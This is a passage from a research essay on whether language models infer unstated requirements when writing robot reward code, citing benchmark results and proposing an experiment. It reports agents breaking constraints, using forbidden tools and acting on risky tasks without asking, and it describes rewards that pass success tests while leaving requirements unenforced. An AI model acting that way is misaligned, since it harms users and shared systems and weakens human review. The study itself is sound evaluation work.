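The model's commonsense closes the gap if policies trained on generated rewards meet an unstated requirement, and still meet it when someone rewords the instruction, switches to another model or runs the robot in new conditions. It hides the gap if the reward looks complete and the policy passes the usual success test, but nothing enforces the requirement. If the robot can't stand up, the gap is neither closed nor hidden, because anyone can see the failure.

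Detecting a hidden gap means scoring the task and the requirement separately. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents doing computer work, such as setting directory permissions. They removed different kinds of information from the instructions and judged every run against the original, complete task.

| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
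|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice because most of the work stays undone. Missing constraints leave the completion rate unchanged, so someone who looked only at that rate would see no problem. The zero is a clear example of this hidden gap, but it isn't a fair measure of commonsense, because some of the constraints were probably impossible to guess and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach.

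### Reasons to trust the model's guesses

Large language models are good at working out what people leave unsaid in ordinary language. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell which background situation a verb brings to mind in different sentences. Several large models scored higher than the human reference. In a building task from *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), one speaker left out details that a listener could infer from the context. Without seeing any examples, a GPT model chose the intended reading 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%.

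Ma and colleagues suggest that a similar ability helps with rewards. They found that Eureka could improve even poor human-written rewards, and their explanation is that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. They write that choosing the variables is mostly a matter of common sense. If they are right, a model with good general knowledge should be able to work out much of what a designer cares about.

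It is also unrealistic to expect people to list everything they want, and a long list causes problems of its own.

### How often models guess what a prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It studies prompts for language-model applications, where a developer writes the prompt once and the model answers many users. The three main tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

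Each task had 20 requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Some came from prompts published by developers. GPT-4o proposed others by brainstorming or by looking at smaller models' mistakes. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Automatic checkers then judged the answers to 100 test inputs per task. In a sample of about 1,100 judgements, the checkers agreed with a human annotator 95.6% of the time.

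The researchers counted a requirement as guessed if a model met it at least 98% of the time when the prompt didn't mention it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Unstated requirements | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Apply to every answer | 53.2% |
| Apply only under certain conditions | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
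| Found by analysing models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The reasoning model, o3-mini, did best, with 44.7%, about a fifth more than Llama. That supports the view that stronger models guess more, though the difference is modest.

The overall figure depends heavily on which requirements are listed. Those that came from models' mistakes, about 42% of the total, were bound to be harder to guess. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the share guessed was only 25.1%.

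The most worrying result is the low rate for conditional requirements, such as warning the user about weather that could make an activity inaccessible on their travel dates. The rate was low even with lenient scoring, in which the checkers counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. If a requirement applies to a fifth of the inputs, a model that always ignores it still scores 80% on it.

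The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice that for stated requirements. At least one combination of model and prompt guessed 65% of the requirements, so models can often guess a requirement, but not reliably.

Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance on unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice the rate for stated requirements. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

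Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated only one, but with 19 the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. An automatic search for the best subset to state raised Llama's accuracy across all the requirements by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. This result is probably the best argument for relying on a model's commonsense, but the search worked because it had a checker for every requirement, including the ones it left out. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may handle long lists of requirements better.

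### What carries over to reward code

None of these figures is an estimate for generated rewards, but some of the patterns probably apply to them. "Slow down near people" is a conditional requirement, and an instruction to run fast does little to prompt a model to include it. Instability between prompts also fits the earlier evidence that a model can write very different rewards from the same instruction.

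Model updates matter less for rewards, because a saved reward function stays the same when the model changes. An update can cause problems only when someone generates a new reward.

Rewards are harder to get right than written answers in another respect. A travel answer meets the requirement for a visa warning by including one, but a reward function can include a term for gentle contact and still train a rough policy. The term may have too little weight, or it may fall when it should rise, like the spin penalty in Eureka's robot-hand reward. A model could therefore include a requirement as often in its rewards as in its answers but enforce it less often.

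### How a complete-looking reward can mislead

DrEureka has already provided one example, the reward whose two careful-looking penalties didn't stop the real robot from falling on its face.

Comparing several candidate rewards may not help much. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examines two rewards that Eureka wrote for the ant in the same round. The main term is named "forward_velocity_reward" in one and "velocity_reward" in the other, but the underlying logic is the same. A reader might take this agreement as confirmation, but the model may have just repeated its default reading of the task.

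People also check less carefully when most of what they see looks fine. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for building a more automatic mode. There is no similar figure for people who review reward code. Their job seems harder, because the effect of a reward shows only after training.

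Rare faults are even harder to catch when a requirement applies only sometimes and viewers can overlook a violation. Suppose a robot passes a person in 5% of its runs, passes too fast in half of those, and a viewer notices half the time. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the viewer would need to watch 239 runs for a 95% chance of noticing the problem.

Default readings also work against people with unusual wishes. The building task in *When Contextual Inference Fails* had a second speaker, who meant her instructions literally. The models still tended to choose readings that seemed plausible in context, though these were often wrong for her.

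Similarly, suppose an engineer wants to find out how much strain a humanoid's motors can take and asks for a reward for the fastest possible run. GPT-4's penalty on motor effort would work against the test, and the engineer might not notice because the penalty looks like good practice. If 95% of users want to spare the motors, the default is right for them but wrong for the other 5%, who receive the same code.

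### Recall and inference

When a model adds a torso height term to a reward, it may have inferred that people want a humanoid to stay upright, or it may be repeating a common recipe. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods that split long tasks into parts, it is reasonable to expect models to write variations of the robot reward code already on the internet.

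On a familiar task, it hardly matters to the user whether the model recalled a reward term or inferred it, since a recalled term can protect a robot just as well. It matters when the task differs from those the recalled term was meant for. Kwon and colleagues reported that GPT-3 was less accurate on games with shuffled payoffs, which is the kind of failure to expect from recall. Good results on standard running tasks can't rule out this kind of failure.

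Ma and colleagues did try a new task, in which a simulated hand spins a pen. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, much like the benchmark's existing task of turning an object. The policy trained on that reward, then on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It learned to spin the pen many times in a row, while a policy trained on the spinning task from scratch couldn't complete one cycle. This is impressive robot control, but the main difficulty was learning the movement. The researchers counted completed spins, so the model didn't have to infer an unstated wish.

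Random goals make recall much less useful. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) built 500 planning problems in which a person has several randomly chosen goals but the robot knows only some of them. The model sees the plan the person expects the robot to follow and has to work out the remaining goals. For example, in a problem about stacking blocks, a step in the plan might suggest that the person also wants one block on top of another.

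Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model tested, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It named all of them, with no extras, in only 15% to 56% of cases. So even a fairly small model can infer some intent without a familiar recipe, but it often misses part of it. Letting the models question a simulated user helped a lot on some types of problem. None of them asked questions unprompted, which isn't surprising because the prompt told them to name the goals. These formal puzzles are also very different from a request to open a cabinet.

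### Tests of current models

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For instance, a model asked to free up space by deleting old documents shouldn't delete files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed, so this score is a poor guide to how models handle everyday requests.

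GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%, so newer models did not always guess better. A common fault was acting without first checking available information, such as the user's calendar. A model that writes rewards from a short code excerpt usually has no further information to check.

Huang and colleagues tested some of the stronger models released since then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two best of five models when the instructions were complete. Averaged over six kinds of incomplete instructions, it succeeded only 17.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Following complete instructions well doesn't seem to guarantee filling gaps well. However, the test put models that stopped to ask for help at a disadvantage, because nobody answered them.

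The same study estimated that answering those requests would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. Agents often notice that they need more information when they lack a goal, but they can carry on without a missing constraint.

Ji and colleagues found a related pattern in coding agents. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code project, without changing the environment or the correct action. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest references, the share was 8.6%.

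The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but not consistently as the purpose became vaguer. The researchers' explanation is that an unclear target raises an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while a vague purpose doesn't. Many omissions in reward design are more like a vague purpose, since nothing in "run as fast as possible" prompts a question about gait. The agents also acted almost as often when a mistake could damage shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it couldn't (65.5%). These tests mostly used smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones may be more careful.

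Style is particularly easy to overlook. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), language models interviewed users to uncover unstated requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary prompting scored below 0.01 on style requirements, while a system with a more structured interview scored 0.55. Style there meant appearance and presentation, but how a robot moves is a similar kind of preference. A short list of topics to raise might therefore help a reward-writing model more than general advice to ask questions.

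### An experiment for generated rewards

These tests cover text, software and planning puzzles, but not robot training. The closest result for reward code, the humanoid that threw its package, concerns a wish stated in the instruction.

A direct test would hold back a requirement that the researchers know and can measure:

1. Remove the requirement from the instruction, the prompt's advice and the fitness function. Keep the relevant variables in the code excerpt, so that the model could write a term for it.
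2. Write several wordings of the instruction that mean the same thing. Keep everything else fixed, as Ji and colleagues did.
3. Ask several models, including two versions of the same one, for several independent rewards per wording.
4. Train policies on each reward. Measure task success and violations of the requirement separately, in the training conditions and in changed ones.
5. Show the code and the success score to engineers who don't know about the requirement, and ask whether they would use the reward.

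The engineers' answers are needed to tell a hidden gap from an obvious one. The choice of requirements matters as well, since one that appears in every published running reward would test little more than recall. For a running humanoid, the set might be:

| Requirement held back | What it tests | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the torso above a certain height | A common wish with well-known reward terms | Torso height |
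| Duck under a low beam listed in the code | Inference, because the usual upright posture is wrong here | Contact with the beam |
| Slow down near a person | A conditional wish | Speed within a metre of the person |
| Push the motors to their limits | An unusual wish that default terms oppose | Motor torque |

Gait is harder to reduce to a number, so researchers could adapt the video ratings that Lee and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1, showing the held-back requirement to the rater but not to the model writing the reward.

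The experiment also needs two comparisons. One is a set of rewards that the same models write when the instruction does state the requirement. If those policies violate it too, the problem lies in writing or training the reward and not in the missing words. The other is a hand-written reward that guides the robot through the stated task and ignores the requirement. With V for the share of runs that violate the requirement, the part of the gap that commonsense closes is

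C = (V_ignored − V_held back) / (V_ignored − V_stated)

C is 1 if the model does as well when the instruction omits the requirement as when it includes it, and 0 if the model does no better than a reward that ignores the requirement. Suppose the violation rates are 80% when the reward ignores the requirement, 24% when the instruction omits it and 10% when the instruction includes it. Then C is (80 − 24)/(80 − 10), or 0.8.

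An average C of 0.8 could conceal a serious problem, because C might be 1 for four wordings and 0 for a fifth. The gap counts as closed only if C stays near 1 for every wording, model and condition. It is hidden wherever C is near 0 but the success score is high and the engineers approve the reward.

The amount of computation is manageable if the researchers start with single rewards instead of full searches. Eight wordings, four models and five rewards for each combination make 160 rewards. Including the version that states the requirement doubles this to 320. Training three policies on each reward takes 960 runs. At Eureka's pace of about 80 policies a day on one machine, each requirement would take about 12 days. Each model would still have written only 40 rewards without seeing the requirement, so even if all 40 led to acceptable policies, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

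The researchers could then run full searches on a few of the combinations, to see how often selection discards rewards that enforce the requirement.
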